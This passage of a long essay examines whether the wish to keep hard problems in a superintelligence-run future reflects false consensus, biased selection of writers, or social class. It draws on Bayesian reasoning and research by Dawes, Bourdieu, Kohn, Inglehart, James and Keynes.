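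Later work has found the same pattern well beyond Stanford. *False Consensus Effect*, a textbook chapter by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests that found a moderate effect overall. It also describes a 2024 study by Furnas and LaPira, in which lobbyists and journalists attributed views to the public that systematically reflected their own. Following public affairs professionally evidently doesn't prevent the bias. In a 2021 experiment by Luzsa and Mayr, people who saw news feeds full of agreement and "likes" overestimated public support for their opinions. An author whose essays attract sympathetic readers is in a similar situation, though Yudkowsky's readers, as we have seen, often told him he was wrong.

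### Why some projection is reasonable

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 1989 that much of this supposed bias is good reasoning, and he restates the argument in *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999). If two people are estimating the share of blue chips in a bag, and one draws a blue chip while the other draws a red one, they should give different estimates because they have seen different evidence. A person's own answer to a question is likewise evidence about how people answer it, and someone with no other evidence would be foolish to ignore it.

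The size of the reasonable adjustment follows from Bayes's rule, which tells us how to revise a belief on new evidence. Let *p* be the share of people who would say yes. With no evidence at all, suppose that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The expected share is then 1/2. Your own "yes" is more probable if *p* is high, so you should now weight each value of *p* in proportion to *p* itself. The expected share becomes

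∫*p*² d*p* / ∫*p* d*p* = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. By the same reasoning, your own "no" would bring the expected share down to 1/3. More generally, if *k* people out of a sample of *n* say yes, the expected share is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If two people give opposite answers and each knows only their own, their estimates of how common an answer is should therefore differ by 33 percentage points. The estimates differed by 29 points among students who faced the real sandwich board and by 17 among those who read the four stories. Gaps of this size are not enough to show that anyone reasoned badly. Dawes's result also implies that a person who wanted hard problems and had no other information would be right to expect that most people want them too.

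Dawes uses a small example to show that projecting reduces error on average. Three people answer two yes-or-no questions. One person answers yes to the first and no to the second, while the other two answer no to the first and yes to the second, so the true shares of yes answers are 1/3 and 2/3. If everyone guesses 1/2 for both questions, the mean squared error is 1/36, or about 0.028. If everyone instead guesses 5/9 for a question they answered yes to and 4/9 for one they answered no to, the error falls to 2/81, or about 0.025. The squared error falls from 1/36 to 1/81 for the two people in the majority, but rises to 4/81 for the third. Projection is therefore a good policy for a group, because most of its members are in the majority, but a bad one for anyone in the minority on the question at hand, which is where critics place Yudkowsky.

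The more someone knows about others, the less their own answer should count, and students at Stanford knew a good deal about other students. In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) tested whether people actually make that correction. They showed 97 undergraduates at Brown University the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". Each student agreed or disagreed, estimated how many people would agree, learned how one other person had supposedly answered, and then estimated again. The table gives these second estimates beside the values from Dawes's formula for a sample of two. The formula's uniform prior need not match what the students believed, so the comparison between the two middle rows matters most.

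| Own answer | Other person's answer | Students' estimate of agreement | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 71.1% | 75% |
| Yes | No | 58.9% | 50% |
| No | Yes | 47.2% | 50% |
| No | No | 40.4% | 25% |

In both middle rows, the student knows of one person who agrees and one who doesn't, so the estimates should match, but they differ by almost twelve points in the direction of the student's own answer. Overall, a student's own answer moved the estimate more than twice as far as the stranger's did. Students also expected the stranger to project, but they hardly changed their own estimates.

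In another experiment, Krueger and Clement explained the bias to some students and asked them to allow for it, showed others the true percentage after every estimate, and did both for a third group. All three groups went on overestimating how many people shared their answers, about as much as students who had received no help. In a third experiment, the bias survived even when students heard that 20 randomly chosen people had all made the same choice. By Dawes's formula, after 20 unanimous yeses, whether one's own answer is yes or no should change the estimate by only about four points, from 91 to 96 per cent. Dawes accepts that overweighting one's own answer in this way is a real error. So the restraint argument isn't undermined merely because Yudkowsky or Soares consulted his own feelings, but neither man can rely on knowing about the bias to keep his estimate sound.

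### Why a utopian writer tells us less than a stranger

Dawes considers the objection that one's own case is not a random draw from the population. He asks in reply why a student's own choice should be better or worse evidence about Stanford students than the previous student's choice. That is a fair answer for undergraduates who turned up to an experiment, but not for people who write about utopia, because love of challenge may be what led them to write.

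Suppose that the share of people who love challenge is either 20 per cent or 80 per cent, and that we think these equally likely. We stop one person at random, and she turns out to love challenge. The probability that the share is 80 per cent is now

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

Now suppose that we hear from someone who writes about utopia, and that 95 per cent of such writers love challenge whichever figure is true of humanity. This writer loves challenge too. The probability of the 80 per cent hypothesis is

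(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.5,

exactly where it started. The writer is perfectly sincere, and we have learned nothing about anybody else.

The chance that ten independent writers all love challenge is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, under both hypotheses, so adding more writers leaves the probability at one half. If ten strangers were chosen at random instead, each one who loved challenge would multiply the odds in favour of the 80 per cent hypothesis by four, and ten in a row would raise them from even to more than a million to one. A reader can therefore learn less about humanity from a movement's many books in praise of difficulty than from a short conversation with a random stranger.

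The two rates cancel completely only if they are equal, which is unlikely. With the rates of 90 and 85 per cent used in the example from the four-step charge, ten independent writers would raise the probability to about 64 per cent. It would take about twenty-four to provide as much evidence as one random person. Yudkowsky and Soares were colleagues, so they are not independent. The strangers who told Soares that a life without problems sounded terrible are probably better evidence than either man's own feelings, because the filter that brought them into the conversation was weaker.

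A filter can even make a person's own preference a misleading guide to other people's. Dawes cites a study by Hoch (1987) in which people predicted how American consumers would answer a survey. Ordinary consumers would have done better to rely more on their own answers, but MBA students would not have, because their answers were negatively related to those of consumers. Something similar could be true of essays on utopia. Few people bother to argue for what everyone already wants, so an author has more reason to defend hard problems if most people seem happy to give them up. In that case, the existence of the essays would count slightly against the idea that humanity agrees with them. No one has measured this, so it remains a possibility rather than an objection.

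The same calculation applies to critics. A randomly chosen person who prefers relief would lower the probability of the 80 per cent hypothesis from 50 to 20 per cent, exactly offsetting a randomly chosen lover of challenge. But the reader who asked Yudkowsky for a place in the Culture was not randomly chosen. If nine in ten of the people who write in to object would prefer relief whatever most of humanity wants, their objections also leave the probability at 50 per cent. A critic who reasons "I would be happy in the Culture, so most people would" also commits the typical-mind fallacy. A critic who says that love of challenge is a minority taste needs survey evidence as much as Yudkowsky does.

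### The psychological unity of humankind

Defenders of the restraint argument can reply that some facts about people can be learned without a survey. A surgeon who has examined one healthy human heart knows how many chambers the next one will have, even if the first patient was eccentric. If love of challenge belongs to human nature in this sense, the filter on utopian writers doesn't bias the conclusion. The calculation above allowed the share of people who love challenge to be 20 or 80 per cent. If the share can only be zero or 100 per cent, a single writer who loves challenge shows that it is 100, because no filter could have selected that writer if the share were zero.

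Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) gives a reason for expecting minds to be this uniform. The human brain contains complex adaptations, which are useful traits that depend on many genes working together. Evolution has to assemble them one gene at a time. If gene B is useful only alongside gene A, it brings little advantage while A is rare, so A must become nearly universal before selection strongly favours B. By the time a trait depends on dozens of genes, almost everyone should carry nearly all of them.

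The argument comes from evolutionary psychology. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) tried to explain how people can share a human nature when each person is genetically unique. Their explanation starts from the fact that sexual reproduction reshuffles the parents' genes in every child. In a simplified case, a mental mechanism needs ten genes, each carried independently by half the population. Only one child in 1,024 would have all ten. If 99 per cent of people carried each gene, about 90 per cent of children would have all ten. A complex mechanism can therefore persist in a sexually reproducing species only if the genes for it hardly vary.

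According to a forum summary, *[SEQ RERUN] The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky concluded that human brains are nearly identical and that all people share similar emotions, tell stories and use the same facial expressions. He was mainly warning readers that, because other humans are so much like us, we naively expect every mind to be, which misleads us when we try to predict a non-human intelligence such as an AI. He thus treats projection as an error when applied to machines but as fairly reliable among humans, and the restraint argument depends on the second point.

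Other writers on the same forum doubted it. Kaj Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* discusses a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, who agree that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving their ancestral environment, but argue that minor adaptations can spread much faster and still have powerful effects. Their further claims about differences between populations are contentious, but the restraint argument doesn't depend on them. It faces a problem even if two sisters want different amounts of difficulty in their lives.

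Galton's survey is also a problem, because some people reported having no mental images, even though the ability to form them looks like a good candidate for a complex adaptation. A defender can answer that a universal mechanism sometimes fails to develop, as eyesight does in people born blind. This may be right about imagery, but it means that a trait can be typical of the species and still be missing in some people. A machine that catered only to the species' typical traits would serve those people badly.

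The theory that complex adaptations are nearly universal doesn't establish that love of challenge is one of them. Perhaps evolution gave people curiosity, a liking for play and a desire for status, and some cultures taught them to value difficulty for its own sake. Hanson's remark about people who want a promotion for the status is consistent with this. To use the theory, a defender would have to show that the shared mechanism produces a wish for hard problems in particular.

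Even a mechanism that everybody shares can give different results in different people. Tooby and Cosmides say that personality traits may be the output of mechanisms common to the species, or may come from genetic noise that disturbs those mechanisms. If everyone had a mechanism that made them seek difficulty when rested and safe, and avoid it when exhausted, a tired peasant and a well-paid researcher would still give opposite answers about utopia. Yudkowsky could then be right that after two months of rest the peasant would miss having something to do, but finding out would require observing rested peasants.

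### How strongly people want it

The unity argument, if it succeeds, shows that nearly everyone has some love of challenge. Justifying restraint requires much more, because people would have to give up relief. Suppose a person gives weight *w* to challenge and 1 − *w* to ease. One future offers an extra amount *c* of challenge, and another offers an extra amount *r* of ease. She prefers the harder future only if *wc* is greater than (1 − *w*)*r*. If *c* and *r* are equal, *w* must be more than one half. A universal human nature might guarantee that *w* is above zero for everyone, but in this equal case a person with a weight of 0.6 would still choose the harder future and a person with a weight of 0.3 the easier one, even though both enjoy a challenge.

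The evolutionary argument allows for this sort of variation. Reshuffling genes can break a mechanism that needs all its parts, but it need not break one whose parts are merely stronger or weaker. A summary of the 1990 paper in *Personality*, from the Center for Evolutionary Psychology, which Tooby and Cosmides founded, says that most heritable variation in personality may be non-adaptive genetic noise, meaning variation that natural selection did not favour. Calling it noise does not imply that people are mistaken about what they want. A woman with a mild appetite for puzzles has no more reason to wish for a stronger one than a man with grey eyes has to wish for brown. So a defender can't assume that coherent extrapolated volition would remove such differences, since it would do so only if people who knew more and thought faster wanted to lose them.

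Psychologists have directly studied one part of love of challenge, which they call need for cognition. The term refers to how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, not how good they are at it. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced the standard questionnaire in *The Need for Cognition* (1982). Respondents rate how far they agree with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" and "Thinking is not my idea of fun". Cacioppo and Petty developed it by trying out questions on university teachers and assembly-line workers, whom they expected to differ, and then tested the questionnaire on students. Whether such differences exist is a separate question from how far they follow social position.

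One of their experiments bears closely on Yudkowsky's claim that making a life easier does not always improve it. Students did a dull number-circling task under either simple or complex rules. Those with a high need for cognition preferred the complex version, while those with a low need for cognition preferred the simple one. Making the task harder therefore improved it for some students and made it worse for others. Because the students differed in which version they preferred, and not only in how strongly they preferred it, no single level of difficulty would have suited the whole group.

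This evidence has limits. A questionnaire of this kind ranks people against one another but doesn't show how many would give up a cure, or even a convenience, for the sake of a hard problem. Circling numbers is also a poor model of the challenges Yudkowsky wants to preserve, because he thinks those should matter to the people who face them. The students were American undergraduates, so their answers don't show what people in other countries would choose.

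Need for cognition also covers only the intellectual side of love of challenge. Someone who hates puzzles may train for years to climb a mountain. Need for cognition is an even poorer guide to how much people want agency or want to be needed. A nurse who agrees that thinking is not her idea of fun may still want her patients to need her as strongly as any researcher wants to be needed. If something in the restraint argument is close to universal, it is more likely to be the wish to be needed than a taste for complex problems.

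## Social position and the taste for difficulty

A university teacher who enjoys hard problems more than an assembly-line worker does may have had that taste since childhood and chosen a career to suit it, or she may have acquired it from twenty years of absorbing work on a secure salary. Critics who call the restraint argument the outlook of a comfortable class assume that the work and the salary came first. If they are right, the taste could spread as more people become comfortable, but if comfort has no effect on it, it will stay about as rare as it is now however rich everyone becomes.

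### Who writes about utopia, and who reads about it

The writers don't fit neatly into one social class. Lederman is a professor, and Soares worked as a software engineer at Google before he joined Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky never attended high school or university and taught himself. But all three choose their own problems and work without supervision, and far fewer people have work like that than have a degree.

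Their readers are easier to describe, because volunteers survey the LessWrong community in most years. The latest figures come from the 2024 census, which 279 people answered, because LessWrong's index page, *Surveys*, lists a 2025 census but no results. The 2024 census's organiser, who writes as Screwtape, later compared readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten with respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, in *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (2025).

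| | LessWrong census, 2024 | Astral Codex Ten readers, 2025 | US adults, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 32 | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| Male | 91.6% | 87.8% | 44.6% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 70.4% | 87.7% | 36.1% |
| Graduate or professional degree | 31.4% | 50.6% | 14.3% |
| Students | 18.9% | 10.6% | 2.7% |

About half of the LessWrong respondents lived in the United States, and most of the others lived in Europe, Canada or Australasia. Only three reported living in India. About 58 per cent worked or studied in computing, including AI. 83 per cent had no children, which may matter here because small children need their parents so much.

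The respondents were less uniformly rich than critics might expect. A few very high earners raised the mean income to about $127,600, but the median was $65,000, and 28 per cent of those who answered the income question earned $25,000 or less. Many were students and about one in ten was unemployed, so "comfortable" probably describes their prospects better than their current finances.

All these people chose to take part, so nobody can calculate how far they differ from the readers who didn't. The LessWrong census drew 3,083 responses in 2016 and 558 in 2023, so the 279 may be unusually loyal users. More than a quarter of them said that the forum had promoted one of their posts to its front page, which Screwtape took as an obvious sign that the survey attracts committed users. Only 153 gave an income. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) counts many more respondents, 5,975,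 but they are also self-selected, and the comparison with American adults is rough because many of the blog's readers live elsewhere. Screwtape also warns that an AI wrote much of the code for the ACX results.

Errors of this kind could easily move a figure by ten points, but a readership that is nine-tenths male and mostly university-educated would almost certainly still be unrepresentative of humanity. However, the census doesn't show that education or security makes anyone love difficulty. To show that, critics need a mechanism, and sociologists and political scientists have proposed several that might work.

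### Bourdieu and the distance from necessity

In *Distinction* (1979), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that people acquire a taste for difficulty when they don't have to worry about necessities. He drew on surveys of 1,217 people in Paris, Lille and a small provincial town during the 1960s. He asked which subjects would make a beautiful photograph, and respondents with more schooling were more likely to say that cabbages or a car crash could. When he showed people a picture of an old woman's gnarled hands, manual workers tended to talk about how hard she must have worked, while highly educated viewers were more likely to discuss it as a picture and compare it with paintings or novels.

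Bourdieu argues that someone who has always had enough money and time can contemplate the form of things without asking what they are for. School then rewards this attitude, and people come to look down on whatever is easy to enjoy. Those with little money learn to like what is practical and filling, partly because they will have to live with it anyway. He also found differences among the well-off. Teachers, who had much education but moderate incomes, favoured austere pleasures such as walking in the mountains, while business owners were more likely to spend money on comfort.

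This extends easily to problems. A man who restores old cars at weekends enjoys an engine that won't start, but a cleaner whose car won't start at five in the morning may lose her job. The fault could be identical, but only the man can treat it as a puzzle, because he has another way to get to work. A writer who has mostly met problems of the weekend kind could sincerely think of difficulty as one of the good things in life, and could forget that other people usually lose something they need because of it.

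Bourdieu studied taste in art, food and furniture, not views about utopia. His results also come from one country sixty years ago. The American sociologists Richard Peterson and Roger Kern reported in 1996 that highbrow Americans had become more likely to enjoy popular culture as well, so the contempt for easy pleasures may have faded. A more serious problem is that his questionnaire tested knowledge of composers and painters, a kind of difficulty that schools teach. It would miss the many people with little schooling who rebuild engines, breed racing pigeons or play in brass bands to a very high standard. So Bourdieu gives critics a good explanation of why educated writers picture the good life as a series of intellectual problems, but he doesn't show that other people have no love of challenge.

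### Kohn and the self-directed job

Melvin Kohn, a sociologist at the US National Institute of Mental Health, studied what people do at work. In the late 1950s he asked parents in about 400 white families in Washington, D.C., half middle-class and half working-class, which qualities they most wanted in a child. Middle-class mothers put more weight on self-control and curiosity, and working-class mothers on obedience and neatness. Their answers overlapped a great deal. Both groups valued honesty highly, and only a minority of mothers in either class put curiosity among their top choices.

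Kohn suspected that parents were preparing children for the working lives they themselves knew. A manager advances by using her own judgement, while a machine operator who does so may be fired. To test this, he used a 1964 survey of 3,101 employed men from across the United States. It recorded how closely each man was supervised, how routine his work was, and how complex his work with data, people and objects was. Men whose work was freer and more complex were more likely to value self-direction, for their children and for themselves. When Kohn compared men with similar working conditions, much of the class difference in these values disappeared.

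A survey at a single date can't show whether men's jobs change them or they choose jobs that suit them, so in 1974 Kohn and his colleague Carmi Schooler went back to 687 of the same men. They looked at intellectual flexibility, roughly the ability to see several sides of a question. Complex work made men more flexible, although the effect was only about a quarter as large as that of their flexibility in 1964. Flexible men also moved into more complex jobs over the decade. This is the closest the older literature comes to a direct test of position against temperament, although intellectual flexibility is not the same as love of challenge.

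The link between position and values has also been found outside the United States. Leonard Pearlin found it among parents in Turin in the early 1960s, and later studies found it among men in Poland in 1978, under a communist government, and in Japan in 1979. Because these societies differ so much, the link is unlikely to be peculiar to American culture. The findings on distress were far less consistent. American managers were less distressed than manual workers, but in Poland the pattern was almost the reverse. Self-directed work seems to lead people to value self-direction without reliably making them happier.

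Kohn measured something closer to agency than to love of challenge. A father can want his son to think for himself without wanting the boy's life to be hard. Kohn's work therefore suggests that Yudkowsky's wish to steer his own life owes something to the kind of work he does, and that people who take orders all day may care less about steering theirs. But it also gives the reason, which is that independence gets them into trouble. If a superintelligence ended the need for supervised work, that reason would disappear too, and nobody knows how much of the preference for obedience would remain.

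### Would abundance spread the taste?

Ronald Inglehart, an American political scientist, turned this kind of thought into a theory of history. In articles and books from 1971 onwards, he argued that people value most what is in short supply, and that their basic values largely reflect conditions during childhood and youth and change slowly afterwards. He therefore expected people who grew up hungry or at war to keep prizing safety and income when they were old and well fed, while their grandchildren would take those for granted and care more about self-expression, free speech and a say in decisions.

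Inglehart tested this by asking people to pick the two most important goals for their country out of four: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. He classed people who chose order and prices as materialists, those who chose a say in government and free speech as postmaterialists, and everyone else as mixed. In surveys of six West European countries in 1970, materialists far outnumbered postmaterialists among people over 65, but the two were about equally common among the youngest adults. As older generations died over the following decades, postmaterialists became more common, much as he had predicted. He and Christian Welzel later used a broader scale, from survival to self-expression values, and found that richer countries mostly scored higher on self-expression.

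Here the critic's own explanation starts to help the defender. Suppose that a quarter of humanity is secure, and that 60 per cent of secure people want real problems left to them, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. The overall share is then

0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.30.

If security causes the difference, an AI that made everyone secure would raise the share of people with a taste for difficulty from 30 to 60 per cent. Yudkowsky and his readers, now in the minority, would then hold a preference that most people shared. These figures are invented, but the share would rise in any version of the argument in which comfort produces the taste. Critics who dismiss the preference as a luxury rarely mention that the superintelligence under discussion would let everyone live in luxury.

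It also matters for CEV, because people who had "grown up farther together" might well have grown up safe. If so, the extrapolated wishes of today's poor could already include a taste for difficulty that they don't yet have.

One reply from critics is that the four goals in Inglehart's survey don't distinguish people who would like a harder life from people who would like an easier one with more freedom. Someone who wants free speech and a say in government wants agency, but she may also want a shorter working week.

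Critics have also disputed his measurements. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out in 1991 that the list includes prices but not unemployment. When inflation falls and jobs disappear, worried people stop choosing prices and can be counted as postmaterialists. Raymond Duch and Michaell Taylor argued in 1993 that education and current economic conditions explain the answers better than security in childhood does. If education matters most, an AI that hands out money but closes the universities might not spread these values.

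The trend also may not extend that far, because Inglehart's Europeans became richer while most of them still had jobs. Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, raises the same doubt about research on work. He argues that economists and psychologists have studied how people find meaning in societies built around employment, and that their findings may not hold where most adults don't work. Knowing that the taste for difficulty rises as people go from poverty to a good salary doesn't let us predict how it would change if they had everything.

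Bourdieu's work on taste suggests that people may praise difficulty partly to set themselves apart from those who like easy things. If so, the praise would stop serving that purpose once everyone joined in, and educated people might start praising easy things instead. Inglehart's idea that people prize what is scarce suggests the opposite, that they would still value hard problems, because these would be very scarce in a solved world. Both predictions are reasonable, but they can't both be right about the same people.

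The most important answer is that even if abundance would spread the taste for difficulty, the abundance has to come first. An AI that withheld the cure for a disease because secure people like hard problems would be denying its patients the security that was supposed to give them that taste. So the argument can't support leaving people in need. It supports something closer to Yudkowsky's proposal to rescue people quickly and then step back. On Inglehart's account, the older generation would also keep the values of its youth. A woman who has carried water for fifty years may never come to like difficulty, and her grandchildren's taste for it is no reason to refuse her a tap.

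The defender still has a good case for keeping the option of difficulty open. If many more people may want real problems in fifty years than want them now, it would be foolish to organise the world so that they could never have any. This is a much weaker claim than that humanity needs difficulty, but a critic who believes that security produces a taste for difficulty can hardly reject it.

### William James at the lake

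No one has made a whole society secure in this sense, but the philosopher William James once visited a small imitation of one. In *What Makes a Life Significant?*, a lecture published in 1899, he recalls a summer visit to Chautauqua, a resort in New York State that offered lectures, music and wholesome exercise to middle-class families. He describes it as "a serious and studious picnic on a gigantic scale". The town had a college and ways to satisfy nearly every want, and he saw no poverty or drunkenness. He came for a day out of curiosity and was so charmed that he stayed for a week.

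When James left Chautauqua, he was surprised to feel relieved. He found himself wanting something savage, even a massacre, to restore the balance. He decided that the place was too tame and lacked danger, effort, and the sight of people struggling against something that might defeat them. Yudkowsky's complaint about the Culture is similar, but Chautauqua had no Minds to overshadow anyone, so James must have been missing difficulty itself.

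If James had stopped there, he would be an ideal example for the critic. He was a Harvard professor and the grandson of one of the richest men in New York State, and Chautauqua bored him. Thousands of other people had paid to go there and presumably enjoyed it. Many had chosen it as a break from work, and they could go home when it ended. James doesn't report asking any of them whether they missed danger.

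But he then accused himself of something similar. On the train to Buffalo he saw a workman high on an iron structure and realised that the heroism he had been missing was all around him, in freight yards, mines and building sites. He had overlooked it because he had been looking for it in books about soldiers and adventurers. For a while he thought, as Tolstoy did, that the labourer's life might be the noblest.

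James then turned to Walter Wyckoff, an academic who had worked his way across the United States as an unskilled labourer. Wyckoff described gangs of men who were paid by the hour and took no pride in their work. They endured hardship for a meal, a bed and a drink, and began again the next morning. James concluded that hardship alone doesn't make a life significant. In his view, a significant life needs both an ideal that the person has chosen and the courage and effort to pursue it.

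James began with a taste for difficulty and ended by denying that difficulty has much value when someone else imposes it. His conclusion would not justify leaving a disease uncured, because patients don't choose their illness as an ideal. He still held that effort is necessary, and his reasons for this were mostly his own reactions to what he saw from a train and read in a book.

The companion lecture, *On a Certain Blindness in Human Beings*, contains better evidence against the critic. James warns that people judge the significance of other lives badly because they are absorbed in their own. His example comes from a journey through the mountains of North Carolina, where settlers had cut down the forest and left ugly clearings with charred stumps and a log cabin. James thought the clearings squalid, but to the settlers the stumps meant hard work and victory. His driver, a local man, told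 him that people there weren't happy unless they were bringing one of these valleys under cultivation.

These people were poor and lived close to necessity, so by Bourdieu's reasoning they should have wanted an easier life. They may have wanted that too. They also needed fields for food, and the driver's remark doesn't show whether any of them would have turned down a field that somebody else had cleared. Still, the remark is a reason not to assume that only comfortable people can enjoy a struggle.

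### The charwoman and the duchess

John Maynard Keynes took up the same question in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that within a century people in progressive countries would be four to eight times as rich and would have solved "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence. He then quoted a comic traditional epitaph for an old charwoman, who tells her friends not to mourn because she is going to do nothing for ever and ever, not even join in the singing in heaven.

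Critics of the restraint argument could cite the charwoman whose epitaph Keynes quotes in "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren". After a life spent cleaning other people's houses, she looks forward to a paradise with no challenge in it, where others will sing and she will do nothing. Keynes thought she was wrong, because life in the age of leisure would be tolerable only for those who took part in the singing, and few of us can sing. People who sweat for their daily bread, he wrote, long for leisure until they get it. He expected a kind of general nervous breakdown, and suggested three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week to keep people contented while they learned to live without necessity.

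This anticipates Yudkowsky's tired peasant by seventy-nine years. Keynes did at least offer some evidence from people who already had leisure. He mentioned the wives of well-to-do men, who had lost their traditional tasks to wealth and found nothing to replace them, and he thought the rich in general had handled their leisure badly. But most professions were closed or hostile to these women, and their husbands controlled much of the money, so their unhappiness may have come from having little agency rather than too few difficulties.

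The charwoman isn't reliable either. The verses were an old joke that educated people enjoyed repeating. Even if a real charwoman had written them, she would have been as tired as Yudkowsky's peasant. Keynes was sure he knew what she would want after a rest, but he had no way of asking her.

Bertrand Russell, an earl, was more suspicious of people in his and Keynes's social position. In *In Praise of Idleness* (1932) he argued that modern machinery made a four-hour working day possible and that only a misplaced reverence for work prevented it. He said the rich had preached the dignity of labour for thousands of years while taking care to avoid it themselves. As a child he had heard an old duchess ask what the poor wanted with holidays, when they ought to work. He wrote that he had never heard working men say they enjoyed manual labour because it fulfilled man's noblest task, and that they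 regarded work as a way to make a living and got their happiness from their leisure.

Russell's suspicion only partly undermines the restraint argument. Unlike the duchess, who recommended toil to other people, Yudkowsky wants challenge for himself too, and he would abolish the drudgery she had in mind. Russell himself hoped that people with more free time would paint, write and pursue scientific curiosity, so the idleness he praised also involved effort. His suspicion does apply to how the remaining problems would be distributed. Writers who defend real difficulty tend to imagine research, exploration and art, but the work an AI leaves undone may include hospital laundry, which would most likely fall to the people who did it before.

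Susskind quotes Alfred Marshall, the economist who taught Keynes, as believing that "man rapidly degenerates unless he has some hard work to do", and also quotes several present-day economists who say that work gives people purpose. He observes that work is at the centre of most people's lives, "not least among those who write about this subject". But he also shows that privileged people haven't always admired work. Plato excluded artisans from citizenship in his ideal state, and Aristotle thought their life ignoble and an obstacle to excellence. So a comfortable position doesn't by itself produce admiration for work, since in Athens it went with contempt for people who had to work with their hands.

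A critic could reply that the Athenians despised toil but still admired difficulty when it came in war, politics or philosophy. This is fair, and it fits Bourdieu well. Privileged people in both periods thought highly of the kinds of effort their own class made, though those kinds changed from one period to the other.

### How much does position explain?

Social position seems to explain quite well which difficulties writers have in mind. It also seems to explain why so many published accounts of utopia contain the same worry, since most of the books are by people who spend their lives on intellectual problems they chose. Position explains less about who shares the worry, because it can't account for disagreement among people who have it in common. The readers who argued under "Amputation of Destiny" probably had much in common with Yudkowsky in education and outlook, but one of them wanted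 to move to the Culture. Hanson, a professor with a great deal of freedom in his work, found Yudkowsky's intuitions strange. Lederman, who blames his own dread on the ethos of the professional class, quotes another member of that class, the philosopher John Danaher, who thinks we should hurry to make human workers obsolete.

The answer also differs from one good to another. Kohn's studies make it likely that social position has a real but moderate effect on how much people value agency. The case for an effect on love of challenge rests on an extension of Bourdieu and on anecdotes from privileged people, and need for cognition may reflect temperament as much as schooling. None of the three theories predicts that comfortable people care more than others about being needed. The charwoman's employers needed her every morning, and she may have grown tired of it.

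Better evidence would have to follow people whose circumstances change for reasons unrelated to their character. In the invented figures, 60 per cent of secure people and 20 per cent of others want real problems left to humans. Suppose a lottery made some insecure people, chosen at random, secure for life. The share among the winners should eventually rise from 20 to 60 per cent if position explains the whole gap, but stay at 20 if the gap exists only because people with a taste for hard problems tend to become secure. A rise to 30 would mean that security accounted for ten of the forty points, and that universal security would lift the share in the whole population from 30 to only 37.5 per cent.

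The researchers would need to wait several years, because answers given in the first months after a win would mostly reflect tiredness. They would also need winners of different ages, since Inglehart's theory predicts a larger change in people who become secure as children. They would have to ask separately about the wish for hard problems, the wish to run one's own life and the wish to be of use to somebody, and specify what people would have to give up to take on the problems. Otherwise, if a winner bought a boat, went into local politics and started looking after her mother, the researchers couldn't tell which of these wishes had motivated her.

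Comparing siblings would be cheaper. They share parents, a childhood home and about half of the genes that vary between people, yet one may end up supervising a laboratory and the other packing boxes. If their taste for difficulty differed as much as it does between unrelated people in the same two jobs, family background would be a poor explanation, and researchers would look instead to the jobs or to differences in temperament that led the siblings to them. Measuring both siblings' taste for difficulty at sixteen, before either had a job, would help distinguish these two explanations.

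## Whether explaining a preference discredits it

Finding the cause of a preference isn't enough to discredit it, because every preference has a cause. Suppose researchers found that a laboratory supervisor loves hard problems because she has had twenty years of secure, absorbing work. A critic who favours the strong conclusion would say that her preference should now count for nothing when people decide what a superintelligence may do. But her brother, who packs boxes, wants an easier life, and that wish has a cause too, so the same reasoning would disqualify it.

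### From the genetic fallacy to debunking

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of how someone came to believe it. Yudkowsky discussed it in *The Genetic Fallacy* (July 2008), a few months before his essay on the Culture. One of his examples is the chemist August Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. So much experimental evidence now supports the structure that the dream no longer matters. Without such evidence, Yudkowsky thinks origins do matter, and that someone who loses faith in a source should seriously doubt every idea that came from it, without assuming the opposite of each. Science fiction is a poor source on what most people want, so if Shulman was right about its influence, Yudkowsky should by this rule re-examine his views on the Minds. Yudkowsky also advises people to be suspicious of accusations about a belief's origins when they already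 dislike the belief, which applies to his critics.

A debunking argument avoids the fallacy by adding a claim about the cause. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) sets out two premises, that some process explains why a person believes something and that this process is "off track", meaning it doesn't respond to whether the belief is true. It follows that the person isn't justified in holding the belief. For example, someone who settles a question by tossing a coin isn't justified in believing the result, because the coin would land the same way whatever the answer.

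The premise about the cause has to be very strong. Kahane mentions a speculation that Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease played a part, it may only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had other reasons to believe, or he may have found good reasons later. The explanation would debunk his belief only if it ruled out such reasons. Explanations of the restraint argument rarely rule them out. A comfortable life may have made James restless at Chautauqua, but his restlessness could still have helped him notice a real fault in the place.

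As Kahane points out, a successful debunking argument shows only that a belief is unjustified, and the belief may still be true. A critic who debunks Yudkowsky's claim that humans need to be needed hasn't shown that most humans would be happy to be useless.

Still, the origin of a preference matters more here than in most disputes. Kahane thinks origins matter most when people have no more reasons to give and rely only on their intuitions. Anyone can check Yudkowsky's arguments about irreversible mistakes without knowing who made them, but his claim that the Minds would spoil human life depends much more on how a reader feels about Aslan, so it is fair to ask where that feeling comes from.

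Kahane cites the philosopher Roger Crisp's suggestion that we value accomplishment independently of pleasure only because early societies that valued it did better than others. This explanation might undermine the belief that accomplishment is good in itself. But if the surviving societies are the ones that valued it, most people alive today should have inherited the value, so critics who use Crisp's explanation will find it harder to call the preference a minority taste.

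### Cohen, White and Vavova

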